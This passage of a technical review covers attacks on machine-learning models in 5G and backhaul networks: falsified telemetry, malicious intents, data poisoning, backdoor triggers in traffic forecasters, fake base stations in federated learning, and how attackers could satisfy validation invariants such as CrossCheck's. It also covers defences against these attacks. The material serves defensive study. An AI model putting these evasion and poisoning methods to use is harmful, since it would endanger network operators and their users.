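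The study is less informative about how large the false readings have to be, because Legashev and colleagues apparently apply the same ε to features in metres, degrees and watts, and they print its value ambiguously. They found that a larger ε produces errors big enough to stand out as anomalies, so this attacker has to weigh damage against the risk of detection.

They also trained detectors to separate altered records from genuine ones. The best, built from many small decision trees, had precision and recall of about 0.98, and removing the records it flagged brought the mean squared error back to 37.55. But the detector was trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on, and half of its examples were altered. If an attacker altered only one record in a thousand, only about 6% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct. The test also did not include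 an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses changes that it misses.

### Guessed changes to six 5G models

The subscriber in *Wild Networks* cannot compute a gradient and can only guess. To simulate this, Apruzzese and colleagues altered public data in ways that a phone's owner could cause, mostly at several strengths, and measured how six prototypes performed. The table shows the results for attacks on models in use.

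| Model's task and accuracy before the attack | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate active from background traffic; accuracy 0.99, F1 0.81 | Six phones sent extra packets or padding | Little effect on three phones' traffic, strong effect on the other three's |
| Estimate a phone's channel quality from radio reports; accuracy 0.95 | Signal strength, packets, bytes | False signal strength caused large losses; packets or bytes alone had no effect |
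| Forecast channel quality from the last 30 reports | One false report a minute for ten minutes | Reports of 0 caused much more error than reports within 3 of the true value |
| Recognise a signal's modulation; accuracy 0.82 (random forest) and 0.72 (neural network) | 25, 50 or 100 of 256 measurements at random, or the 25 most important | Both failed under strong random changes; the neural network lost more |
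| Allocate power to 20 phones at four base stations | One phone's reported position | The attacker gained about 3% in spectral efficiency (data rate per unit of bandwidth); others in the cell lost 3–20% |
| Assign connections to network slices, i.e. separately managed shares of the network; accuracy 1.00 | Hour and day, in every combination | No effect |

Guessing worked against five of the six, but unevenly. When the attacker raised packets and bytes together in the channel-quality test, small changes did more harm than large ones, which an attacker who never sees the output could not discover.

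For two of the tasks, Apruzzese and colleagues compared their results with earlier optimised attacks. In the earlier attack on the same power-allocation model, an attacker who controls all 20 phones and shifts their positions by centimetres can cut spectral efficiency by up to 60% with full knowledge of the model, or 20% if they can only query it. A single phone with a crudely falsified position reduced the performance of another phone in its cell by about as much as the query attack. Optimisation made very small changes effective, but an attacker has little reason to keep changes small if the network doesn't check positions.

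In modulation recognition, an optimised attack was highly effective when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. An attack was much less successful when the attacker had no access to the model and faced realistic limits on what they could transmit.

The channel-quality forecaster has the most in common with a backhaul model because it also predicts a link's condition from recent readings. Its data came from a working 5G operator, with one report per second. Each forecast uses the last 30 reports, so a false report stays in the input for half a minute. Ten false reports in ten minutes are fewer than 2% of the total, but they can put a false value into about half of all forecasts. The model also updates its parameters with every report, including the false ones. However, the forecaster relies on phones to report their own channel quality, whereas a subscriber cannot rewrite a backhaul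 radio's readings.

### Noise in an optical attack detector

The experiment closest to backhaul equipment used fibre. Knapińska and Furdek (2025), in *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors*, studied models that detect tampering with an optical signal. Their data came from a laboratory network of six nodes and ten fibre links, where researchers carried out real attacks on the signal. They injected a jamming signal inside the monitored channel's frequency band, injected a stronger one outside it to draw away amplifier power, and squeezed the fibre to disturb the light's polarisation. Each attack had a weaker and a stronger version.

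The models take as input 31 parameters that operators already record, such as received optical power, error rates and the Q-factor, a measure of signal quality. Knapińska and Furdek trained three kinds of classifier, with 15 attack samples for every 100 normal ones, and averaged their results over 100 repetitions. When trained on all the attacks together, the classifiers had a balanced accuracy between 0.91 and 0.99. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of normal samples classified as normal.

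Knapińska and Furdek then used an explanation method to find which parameters most influenced each classifier. They retrained the classifiers on only the 10 to 12 most useful parameters, which made them faster and usually no less accurate. They then replaced the most influential parameter with noise and compared the full and reduced classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy lost with 31 parameters | Accuracy lost with 10–12 parameters | Gain in decision speed from the reduction |
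|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00% | 3.13% | Up to 25% faster |
| Boosted decision trees | 1.43% | 1.59% | About twice as fast |
| Support vector machine | 8.70% | 12.54% | Up to 64% less time |
| Average | 3.71% | 5.75% | |

A classifier with fewer input parameters has less evidence to make up for a corrupted one. The effect was greatest for strong jamming inside the channel's band, where the loss grew from 0.84% to 9.00%. But it varied a great deal between models. The boosted trees became twice as fast and lost almost no resilience, so an operator would do better to test each model than to assume that a faster one is always less secure.

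The experiment does not measure the worst case, because only the choice of parameter was planned. The noise was neither optimised nor limited by a budget. A better-informed attacker might do more harm with less noisy data. Knapińska and Furdek found that the classifiers start from an attack probability of about 0.1 and output "no attack" unless some reading stands out. An attacker trying to hide jamming could therefore overwrite the readings that reveal it with normal values, which would push the output towards "no attack" more reliably than noise.

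### Jamming and the correct answer

The definition of an adversarial input assumes that the correct answer y stays the same, but jamming changes the link itself, so the correct answer may change too. If it does, the loss should compare the model's output with y′, the correct answer after the attack.

In the two-route example, the original readings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of −0.12. A weak interfering transmission raises the error reading from 0.5 to 0.8. The score becomes 0.48 + 0.40 + 0.15 − 1 = 0.03, and the controller moves the traffic to fibre. If the errors mean the link is losing data, fibre is the correct choice and the attacker has harmed the link without fooling the model. If the radio can still correct the errors and deliver all the traffic, the switch is unnecessary and the transmission has produced an adversarial input. The three readings are the same in both cases, so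 an engineer needs other evidence, such as a count of lost packets, to tell the cases apart.

Some attacks target both the link and the detector that monitors it. For example, an attacker might jam a fibre and also feed the detector a false Q-factor reading for it.

When the receiver is itself a neural network, fooling the model is the same as breaking the link. Usama and colleagues simulated such a receiver and found that a signal designed to confuse it often caused more errors than ordinary jamming. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also compares adversarial attacks with jamming in simulations. A backhaul radio that decodes its signal with conventional algorithms doesn't have this weakness, even if a model elsewhere processes its telemetry.

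Altered telemetry can also be indistinguishable from genuine telemetry, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with images. A photograph with a few altered pixels still shows the same object, so a good enough model should classify it correctly. But slightly heavier rain could also produce the altered readings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and then 0.04 would be the right score. These three numbers alone aren't enough for any model to distinguish false readings from genuine ones. Better training can make a model less sensitive to small changes, but separating false rain from real rain requires evidence from another source.

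### Harmful requests in ordinary form

The definition fits even less well when the input is an instruction. In intent-based networking, an operator states the result it wants, and software translates this "intent" into network settings. For example, an operator might ask the network to keep a site's traffic on its microwave link overnight. If an attacker submits that request just before a storm, the site can lose its connection even if the software translates the request perfectly. The attacker has no genuine input x to alter and no numerical budget, and the software makes no error. The fault lies in who sent the request and why.

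Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* describes research from the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs on detecting malicious intents. In the researchers' threat model, an attacker has obtained a valid key to the interface that accepts intents and submits malicious ones as routine updates. In *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025), the attacker instead alters legitimate intents on their way to the network. Authentication can expose these alterations, but not a malicious intent submitted with a valid key.

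The Ottawa and Nokia researchers created 1,100 intents, partly with a large language model. For the malicious ones, they wrote 20 attacks and produced nine variants of each. One variant replaces a rule that discards traffic and logs it fully with one that discards it but logs less. The malicious intents were hard to detect from their wording alone. A filter with 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of them, although 96% of the intents it flagged were labelled malicious.

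The researchers therefore looked for patterns in the order and timing of requests. Their detectors examine runs of up to six consecutive intents and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. They tested four patterns, in which malicious intents arrived at a fixed average pace, at random, increasingly fast or increasingly slowly. A detector trained on labelled examples caught between 75% and 96% of the runs that contained a malicious intent. Another, trained only on normal activity, caught the most in three of the four patterns but missed about a third of the runs in the fixed-pace pattern. An earlier detector that judges one request at a time caught roughly 50% to 60% of malicious cases.

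These figures need caution because Help Net Security gives no false positive rate for the new detectors, and one that flagged nearly every run would also catch nearly every attack. The researchers also relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious, to imitate ambiguous cases. If the malicious set began with 200 intents (the 20 attacks and their 180 variants), it ended with 250, of which 90 were harmless. A detector that classified every request correctly by its content would then flag only 160 of those 250, or 64%. Part of the advantage of examining runs may therefore come from how the researchers built the test.

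The experiments also tested only detection. They did not measure how a malicious intent affects a network, and they used no backhaul equipment. An intent can still become an adversarial input in the strict sense if an attacker words it so that the software produces settings that contradict its plain meaning. Training a better translator could help with that kind of error. If the translation is correct but the request is malicious, the operator has to protect its keys, limit what each key can change and check risky requests before the network acts on them.

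## Corrupted training data

Poisoning corrupts training data or model updates so that the trained model makes errors, either in general or in cases the attacker chooses. Unlike an adversarial input, it changes the model's parameters, so the errors can continue after the attacker loses access. According to *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026), the attacker may falsify readings, labels or the parameter changes that participants exchange when they train a model together.

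### What the attacker wants from the trained model

An untargeted attack makes a model less accurate overall, for example by raising a traffic forecaster's error at every site. A targeted attack makes it wrong in chosen cases, such as when it forecasts one site's load on Friday evenings. A backdoor leaves the model accurate until its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker has chosen. The model then gives the output the attacker wants.

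An ordinary accuracy test can miss targeted attacks and backdoors. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) reports an experiment with classifiers for computer-network data. Flipping 1% of the labels at random cut accuracy to about 4%, a surprisingly large drop that an accuracy test would reveal. Altering the features of 1% of the data left accuracy at about 96%, even though the attack succeeded about 96% of the time.

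For backhaul, the number of examples per category matters as much as the percentage of labels corrupted. Musumeci and colleagues had 2,513 labelled windows of microwave failures, of which only 49 showed interference. An attacker who changed 1% of the labels, or 25 windows, could relabel about half of the interference examples. Nobody has published a test of this attack on their classifier. An expert can check for false labels by comparing them with the readings. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that poisoned data with wrong labels are generally easier to detect than those whose labels look right.

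### Choosing data with the training in mind

A poisoner has to predict how training will react to false data. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels. Zheng and Li (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, the first systematic study of such attacks on traffic forecasters, write it in essentially this form:

maximise the average of L(f_θ̂(x), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

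where θ̂ minimises the average of L(f_θ(x + δ_x), y + δ_y).

The lower line represents the operator's training, which fits the parameters to the altered data as closely as possible. In the upper line, the attacker chooses δ to maximize the trained model's error on genuine data. The attacker changes both x and y because each byte count in a traffic series is first a value to forecast and later an input to other forecasts. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the attacker instead chooses δ to bring the model's outputs close to the ones they want.

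Suppose a simple model forecasts a site's Friday load with a single number θ, and training picks the θ with the smallest squared error. That θ is the average of past Friday loads. If ten Fridays each had a load of 100 megabits per second, the forecast is 100. An attacker who can change two of the readings by up to 20 can raise the forecast to at most 104, by raising both readings to 120.

Training a neural network has no such simple formula, so Zheng and Li's attacker trains substitute models and adjusts the false data according to how those models turn out.

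### Why retraining helps the attacker

Each time an operator retrains a traffic forecaster on recent telemetry, an attacker gets another chance to corrupt the forecaster. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries every week has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of succeeding at least once in a year.

False readings can affect more than one version of the model. If an operator retrains every week on the last eight weeks of data, a week of false readings enters eight successive training sets. If the operator instead keeps updating the existing parameters, the effect has no fixed end date. An attacker can also spread a change over many training cycles so that no single step sets off an alarm.

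*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) focuses on poisoning because O-RAN, an open design for radio access networks, involves more data than is practical to check manually, which gives attackers room to insert altered samples.

### Poisoning a central traffic forecaster

Zheng and Li used records of text messages, calls and internet traffic from Milan and the province of Trentino, published by Telecom Italia. The records divide each area into square cells, which Zheng and Li treated as base stations. They picked 100 cells per area, made 20 of them malicious and tested the forecasts on the last seven days. The data describe demand in the radio access network in late 2013, before 5G. A site's backhaul has to carry the same demand, so the type of forecast applies to 5G backhaul better than the exact error figures do.

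In the central version, every cell uploads its data to one server, which trains the model. Each malicious cell knows only its own data and can change each value by up to 20% of the range of its own traffic. For internet traffic in Milan, the attack raised the mean squared error of a recurrent neural network from 0.108 to 0.368. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the operator uses, because false data prepared on a different type of network still raised the error to 0.279.

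Zheng and Li's best defence assumes that traffic rarely jumps between neighbouring time points. It adds up the jumps within each training sample and removes the samples with the largest totals. This brought the Milan error back down to 0.137. However, the defence was helped by removing the same proportion of samples as there were malicious cells, which a real operator wouldn't know, and by an attacker that didn't try to keep the false data smooth.

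### Backdoors in forecasts

Research on backdoors in forecasters has used road traffic, weather and electricity data rather than telecom data. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) published the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series at once. Their attacker alters 3% of the time points in 30% of the series. At each chosen point, the attacker inserts a four-step trigger followed by the seven-step pattern that the model should forecast, so that the model learns to expect the pattern after the trigger.

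On one road-traffic dataset, the attack reduced the average distance between the models' forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 35.6 to 17.5, while raising the error on clean data only from 17.3 to 18.2. Much of the reduction in distance did not depend on careful trigger design, since random triggers reduced it to 22.0. The attack worked best at times when a clean model forecast badly. On backhaul, those times might include storms or major events, when a wrong forecast also does the most damage.

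Two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at finding the data BackTime had altered. But a later paper, *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that the same detectors could partly separate BackTime's poisoned data from clean data on three electricity-related datasets. The paper's own attack was harder to detect. When set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the detectors flagged at most 8% of inputs with a trigger. The attack also controlled forecasts up to 720 steps ahead, compared with 12 for BackTime, and worked when only 1% of the training samples were poisoned.

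BadTime assumes that the victim sends its data to an outside company for training and that the attacker controls that company, which corresponds to the supplier among the six access points. The victim keeps a clean copy of the data and can use it to repair the model. Further training on half of the original training data removed the backdoor almost entirely. An operator whose own telemetry store is poisoned has no clean copy to use this way.

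The false part of a forecast does not have to follow the trigger immediately. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the trigger determines where in the forecast the false pattern appears. An engineer who looks for a suspicious reading just before the false pattern could therefore look in the wrong place.

A backdoor has no effect until someone puts its trigger into the model's live input. A subscriber might try to trigger one in a traffic forecaster by sending real traffic, but they can only increase the byte counts, and other people's traffic would distort the pattern. An attacker who controls the router that reports the counts can raise or lower the reported values to match the trigger exactly.

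### Training across sites without sharing the data

In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a server. The server combines these updates into a new shared model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats for many rounds. Operators might choose this method because traffic records can reveal private information and are costly to move. The microwave models described earlier all learn from data collected in one place, so the attacks below matter for backhaul only if operators adopt federated learning there.

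The method gives a malicious site more power, because the site can send any parameters without having to create false data that would produce them. The usual way to combine updates is to take their mean. If nine sites report 1 for some parameter and one reports 11, the mean is (9 + 11) / 10 = 2. That one site could move the mean by any amount by reporting a large enough number.

Several rules limit this influence:

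- The median takes the middle value of each parameter. In the example it is 1, however large the tenth site's number is.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end also gives 1. If two sites report 11, however, one of them remains and the result is 2.25.
- Distance-based selection keeps the updates that lie closest to other updates. Krum keeps one, and Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them.

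All three work only if enough sites are honest. With five malicious sites out of ten, the two middle values are 1 and 11, and the median is 6. With six, both middle values are 11, so the malicious sites control the median completely. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which describes a similar design in which vehicles train a shared attack detector, acknowledges that the combination rule no longer guarantees protection if attackers control more of the fleet than it can tolerate.

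### When a minority becomes a majority

Zheng and Li found that robust rules can fail even when only 20 of 100 sites are malicious. In their federated test, the server picked ten sites at random in each of 100 rounds. Each malicious site worked alone. It reversed the direction of the last shared update, adjusted the result to increase the error and then magnified it. The table shows the mean squared error for internet traffic.

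| How the server combined updates | Milan | Trentino |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 0.110 | 4.80 |
| Mean | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁹ |
| Median | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁵ |
| Trimmed mean | 8.0 × 10⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁴ |
| Multi-Krum | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁶ |
| Size limit and mean | 0.156 | 4.56 |
| Size limit and median | 0.123 | 5.50 |
| Size limit and trimmed mean | 0.125 | 5.24 |
| Size limit and Multi-Krum | 0.116 | 5.20 |

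The random choice of sites explains the failures. On average, two of the ten are malicious, but the number varies between rounds. The trimmed mean dropped two values at each end, so if three malicious sites pushed the same way, one of their values could remain. About a third of rounds include at least three malicious sites. Multi-Krum kept six updates, so with five malicious sites at least one bad update had to remain. Only about 2.5% of rounds include five or more, but the chance of at least one such round in 100 is about 92%, and a single one can ruin the model if the bad update is large enough.

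Limiting the size of updates prevents an occasional bad update from doing unlimited damage. In Zheng and Li's work, this brought the error close to normal even though the limit was loose, at up to 40 times the median size, and the attacker knew how to stay below it.

### Fake base stations

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attacker who adds fake base stations to the training, because taking over 20 real ones would be difficult. The attacker knows only the initial and current shared models, and not the other stations' data or updates or how the server combines updates. In every round, the fake stations send parameters that pull the shared model back towards its untrained starting point and beyond.

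Zhang and colleagues used internet traffic from the same Milan data, with 100 randomly chosen cells as stations and a 20% share of fake ones. The model forecasts one time step ahead. The next table gives the mean absolute error for six of the nine combination rules they tested, with errors above 100 recorded as 100. The last column gives the error under Zheng and Li's attack in the same set-up.

| Rule | No attack | Fake stations | Zheng and Li's attack |
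|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.211 | 100 | 0.698 |
| Median | 0.211 | 100 | 0.217 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 100 | 0.239 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 100 | 0.225 |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with a model trained on the server's own data | 0.242 | 100 | 3.182 |
| GLID, the study's own defence | 0.211 | 72.4 | 0.212 |

The other three rules also reached 100 under the fake-station attack. GLID discards unusual values of each parameter and gives more weight to values near the mean. It stopped the five older attacks but gave no practical protection against the new one, which raised the error to over 300 times the normal level.

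The size of that error is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.5 for the same test, but a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is about 5,200 here. The two figures therefore cannot describe the same forecasts on the same scale. It is clearer that the other rules failed, although this too is based on one study's measurements.

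The median's failure with 20% fake stations is surprising because a median should tolerate malicious values until they make up half the total. The error was 0.229 with 5% fake stations and 0.258 with 10%. One possible explanation is that the median guarantees a result within the range of honest values only for a single round. Suppose eight honest sites report 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which gives a median of 1.0. Two malicious sites that report high values raise it to 1.15. The honest sites then start the next round from the shifted model, and the malicious sites can shift it again. If honest training does not fully undo each shift, the shifts add up.

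The attack also works only if the server accepts updates from stations the operator never built. An operator has a list of its own sites and could reject updates from unknown senders, but this experiment does not include that check. The threat is more realistic where several companies train a model together, or where an intruder has stolen a real site's credentials.

*Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2024) later applied the attack and GLID to digital twins, which are software copies of a network. *Digital Network Twins for Next-generation Wireless* (2024) reports that a version of the attack defeated every combination rule tried in a similar test.

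### Newer ways to limit an update

Newer research has looked for rules that limit a participant's influence without discarding its update. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Ma, Yang and Jiao, 2025) presents one for traffic forecasting. "Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Part of the rule uses only whether a site's parameter is above or below the shared one. In the example of ten sites, a report of 11 would then shift the shared value no more than a report of 1.1.

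Ma and colleagues tested the method on the Milan data, similar data from Trentino and two weeks of 4G traffic from a private operator. On the Milan data, they varied a ratio, apparently the share of malicious participants, between 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Going from 0 to 0.3 raised the typical error by about 6% for forecasts an hour ahead and 20% for forecasts a day ahead. These results are far better than those for the fake-station attack, but the two studies measure error on different scales and their attackers may behave differently, so the results don't show that the newer method would stop fake stations.

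Outside telecoms, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents an aggregation rule with a mathematical limit on how far malicious updates can shift the result. The rule runs fast enough for large neural networks. In experiments it neutralised many existing attacks, and it lost little accuracy when there was no attack. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) describes a method for identifying bad participants before they send updates. It predicts from a device's traffic whether the device belongs to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices. The simulations covered only botnets, and a fake base station might not produce similar traffic.

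Recommendations still include the older rules despite their bad results. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* proposes the median and the trimmed mean, although it combines them with data validation and trust scores for participants.

### Honest sites that look malicious

Robust rules treat an unusual update as suspect, but honest sites also differ from one another. The tenth site in the example might serve a stadium, and its report of 11 might be correct. The median would then ignore the only site with data from match days, and the shared model would underestimate that site's load when the backhaul is busiest.

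Zheng and Li's results for Trentino suggest that defences can make forecasts less accurate. With the size limit alone, the error under attack was 4.56. Adding the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum raised it by 14% to 21%, and Zheng and Li suggest that these rules may have discarded useful information. In Milan, the same additions lowered the error. Their filter for sudden jumps also had mixed results. It reduced the error for internet traffic in Trentino to below its level before the attack, but raised the error for voice calls from 1.14 under attack to 1.54.

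An operator could group similar sites and compare each site only with its own group, so that a stadium is judged against other stadiums. However, small groups are easier to take over. An attacker needs 51 sites to control the median of 100, but only six to control the median of a group of ten. Limiting the size of each site's contribution requires no grouping and lets an unusual site keep some influence, but a malicious site keeps the same amount.

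As with false and real rain, the value alone may not be enough to tell a false reading from a real one. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar problem with false readings at run time on a Californian motorway. The attacker lowered the reported speed on a short stretch from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour, which looks like the start of a traffic jam, and the forecast fell to 31. A detector that compared the stretch with neighbouring sensors kept the forecast at 60.3, because a real slowdown would have affected them too. The equivalent check for the stadium would be to compare its traffic count with the count at the far end of its backhaul link, which should be just as high if the crowd is real.

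## Data validation

Data validation means checking data before a model or controller uses them, for example by comparing a stadium's traffic count with the count at the far end of its link. Validation can test whether data are well formed, plausible, from the claimed source or true. False data can pass the first three tests.

| Question | Typical check | False data that still pass |
|---|---|---|
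| Are the data well formed? | Every field is present, with the right type and unit | Any false number in the right format |
| Are they plausible? | Each value lies within physical limits and its usual range | A false value close to normal |
| Do they come from the claimed source? | A valid signature and a recent timestamp | A false reading from a faulty or compromised device |
| Are they true? | Independent measurements agree | False readings from sources that the attacker controls together |

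Format checks mostly catch software faults, such as a router update that sends a number where the receiving software expects text. Plausibility checks catch values that are impossible or very unusual. However, *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) found that the false data behind network outages often look possible but don't match the network at that moment. In the two-route example, an attenuation reading of 0.5 is normal in light rain but false in the storm.

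### What a signature proves

A device signs a message by using a secret key to compute a short code from its contents. If someone without the key changes the message, the code no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. A timestamp inside the signed message stops an attacker from resending an old reading as new.

Signatures would protect telemetry on an exposed satellite link by revealing changes, which encryption alone doesn't always do. They would also let an operator reject model updates from fake base stations, which have no key from the operator. If the telemetry store keeps each reading's signature, the operator can find readings that someone altered later.

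A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a reading is true, because a compromised or faulty device signs false readings with its own valid key. Krentsel and colleagues describe a bug that made routers send some telemetry messages twice, with one copy reporting that no packets had arrived. The control software classified working connections as faulty and stopped using them. Signatures wouldn't have helped, because the router itself produced both copies.

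An attacker can cause this kind of error on purpose. *PathSafe* (Monaco, Antonijević and colleagues, 2025) warns that weaknesses in centrally controlled networks can let attackers deceive the controller about how the network is connected. The operator has to compare a signed message with other evidence to find out whether it is true.

### Outages caused by false inputs

The most developed system for such comparisons comes from a cloud provider's wide-area network (WAN), which connects distant data centres. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the internal reports on every major outage in this network between 2019 and 2024. Incorrect inputs to the controller were the most common root cause and led to more than a third of the outages.

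In one case, the software that assembles a map of the network stopped waiting for all routers to respond, so the map lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller chose the best routes for that map and so restricted traffic that the real network could have carried, and congestion followed. Existing checks had confirmed only that the map wasn't empty and that no region was missing entirely.

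These outages all happened at one company and were caused by bugs, not attacks. Practitioners at other cloud providers described similar problems, but an earlier analysis of more than 100 outages at Google did not find incorrect inputs to be the leading cause. For backhaul, the exact share of outages caused by incorrect inputs matters less than the mechanism, since any controller that acts on its inputs without checking them can cause an outage while working as designed.

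### Signals and invariants

CrossCheck tests two inputs to the controller. The demand input lists how much traffic enters the network at each router and where it leaves. The topology input lists which links are up and how much they can carry. CrossCheck compares both with three types of signal that it collects from the routers:

- Status indicators show whether each end of a link detects a physical signal and whether it receives regular test messages from the other end, which gives four indicators per link.
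- Byte counters show how much traffic one end sent and the other received. CrossCheck reads them every ten seconds.
- Forwarding entries show which path each flow takes. Combined with the demand input, they predict the load on every link.

It then relies on invariants, which are relations that correct measurements must satisfy. For a link from router X to router Y, the main ones are

sent by X = received by Y (link),

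total into X = total out of X (router),

load predicted from demand = sent by X = received by Y (path).

Real measurements satisfy these equations only approximately, because clocks differ slightly, packets are in transit or get lost, and routes change while the routers are counting. The next table shows how well the invariants held over two weeks.

| Invariant | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| Status at both ends of a link | Agreed 99.98% of the time |
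| Traffic at both ends of a link | Within 4% on 95% of links |
| Traffic into and out of a router | Within 0.21% at 95% of routers |
| Predicted and measured load on a link | Within 5.6% on 75% of links, and within 15.3% on 95% |

Krentsel and colleagues therefore treat two traffic values as equal if they differ by less than 5%. On a 225-megabit backhaul link, an attacker could falsify a count by about 11 megabits per second without failing the comparison. The router invariant is much tighter because one device makes all the measurements, but this also makes it the easiest invariant for a single compromised router to satisfy with false numbers.

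Experts wrote CrossCheck's invariants by hand, but software can now find many of them. In *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems*, Hè, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) give a language model the names of a network's counters and let it propose which types of measurement could be related. An ordinary program then tests every proposed relation on recorded data, so the language model cannot add a false relation by itself. On a production network with roughly a hundred routers, the method found 41 relations in ten minutes, and the operator considered all of them genuine. Measurements from the two ends of a link agreed in 96.5% of cases.

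The method also works with ordinary interface counters alone, which would suit a backhaul operator that has no demand input. But a relation found in old data may not always hold. For example, Krentsel and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper that if all routers at one location carry no traffic during the observation period, software may derive a rule that their counters must always be equal. That rule would fail as soon as the routers returned to service.

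### Repair by voting

Router readings can be wrong too, so CrossCheck estimates the true load on each link before it tests the inputs. For the link from X to Y, it has five estimates: the counter at X, the counter at Y, the load predicted from demand, and two values calculated from the router invariant, one at each end.

Suppose X receives 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic on three links and sends 50 and 70 units on two others. The link to Y must then carry

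100 + 40 + 60 − 50 − 70 = 80.

This calculation depends on readings from the neighbouring links, any of which could be false. CrossCheck therefore runs it 20 times, each time choosing at random among the available values for each neighbouring link, and keeps the most common result. The share of runs that produced this result becomes its weight in the vote, while the counters and the demand prediction each have a weight of 1. CrossCheck treats values within 5% of one another as the same and chooses the value with the most weight. It settles the link with the clearest result first, then repeats the process for the rest.

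If a fault makes both counters on the link read 120, the other three estimates still give 80, and 80 wins by three votes to two. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck detects and repairs any corruption of the counters on one link. The proof assumes that the demand, the paths and the counters on all other links are correct, apart from normal noise. A link at the edge of the network has a router at only one end, so it has only three estimates, but two of them remain correct.

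Automated research may improve the repair step. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), language models revised a repair program over 300 rounds in about eight hours. The final version scored 95%, compared with 86% for the method Krentsel and colleagues published in 2024. The task was to repair faulty readings, so the score doesn't measure how well the program would handle readings chosen by an attacker to defeat it.

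### The final test

CrossCheck tests the demand input by comparing the load it predicts on each link with the repaired load. A false demand usually causes disagreements along whole paths, while a broken counter affects only a few neighbouring links. CrossCheck therefore accepts the demand if enough links agree. After a two-week calibration in the cloud network, it counted a link as agreeing if the two loads differed by at most 5.588%, and required agreement on more than 71.4% of links.

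The topology test is simpler. It counts a link as up if most of five signals indicate that it is. The signals are the four status indicators and a repaired load above zero.

Some false demands pass the test because they imply the same load on every link as the true demands. Suppose A sends 100 units to D and B sends 100 units to E, all through one shared router. If the demand input lists A to E and B to D instead, every link still has the expected load. This should matter less in backhaul because most traffic runs between a site and the core, so a false demand for one site conflicts with the counters on that site's own link.

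### Tests on live data and in simulation

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks on live data from the cloud provider's network, without letting it affect the routes. It raised no false alarms and caught the only known incorrect input, which came from a bug that had doubled every demand in one copy of the database for most of three days. The existing checks had missed it. When run on past data, CrossCheck also detected a false topology that had caused an outage by taking all of one router's healthy links out of use.

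This evidence is encouraging but limited, because four weeks without a false alarm is still compatible with a long-run rate of about one every nine days, and a doubled demand is easy to detect. The system also needed adjustments to work on real data. For example, some manufacturers' routers count packet headers and others don't, which made measured loads about 2% higher than predicted ones. A backhaul operator with equipment from several manufacturers can expect similar discrepancies.

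Krentsel and colleagues simulated smaller errors by removing traffic from the demand input. CrossCheck detected 74% of the errors that amounted to 2–3% of total traffic and all errors of 5% or more. It raised no false alarms when up to 30% of counters were set to zero, or when whole-router failures made up to 25% of telemetry wrong. But false alarms began once more than 4% of routers failed to report their forwarding entries. On a research network of 22 routers with 30% of counters faulty, CrossCheck rejected correct demands over 90% of the time without its repair step and less than 2% of the time with it.

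Krentsel and colleagues designed CrossCheck to find bugs, and none of the simulated errors was chosen to deceive it. They note that random telemetry errors make a false demand easier to detect, because more comparisons fail. An attacker would choose false readings that make the comparisons succeed.

An attack on a single site could also be too small to detect. About 75% of links agree in normal operation, and the alarm sounds when the share falls to 71.4%. In a network of 1,000 links, roughly 36 more links would have to disagree to trigger the alarm. A false demand for one site would affect perhaps five links, so it would probably not raise an alarm. To protect individual sites, an operator would have to test each site's links separately and accept more false alarms.

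### How many devices an attacker needs

The example with router X shows how an attacker could try to satisfy the invariants. The true loads are 80 on the link to Y and 70 on the link to a third router, Z. The attacker wants the link to Y to look overloaded, at 120.

| Routers the attacker controls | False reports | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| X | X reports sending 120 to Y | X appears to receive 200 and send 240; Y reports receiving 80 |
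| X | X also reports sending only 30 to Z | X's totals now balance, but Y reports 80 and Z reports 70 |
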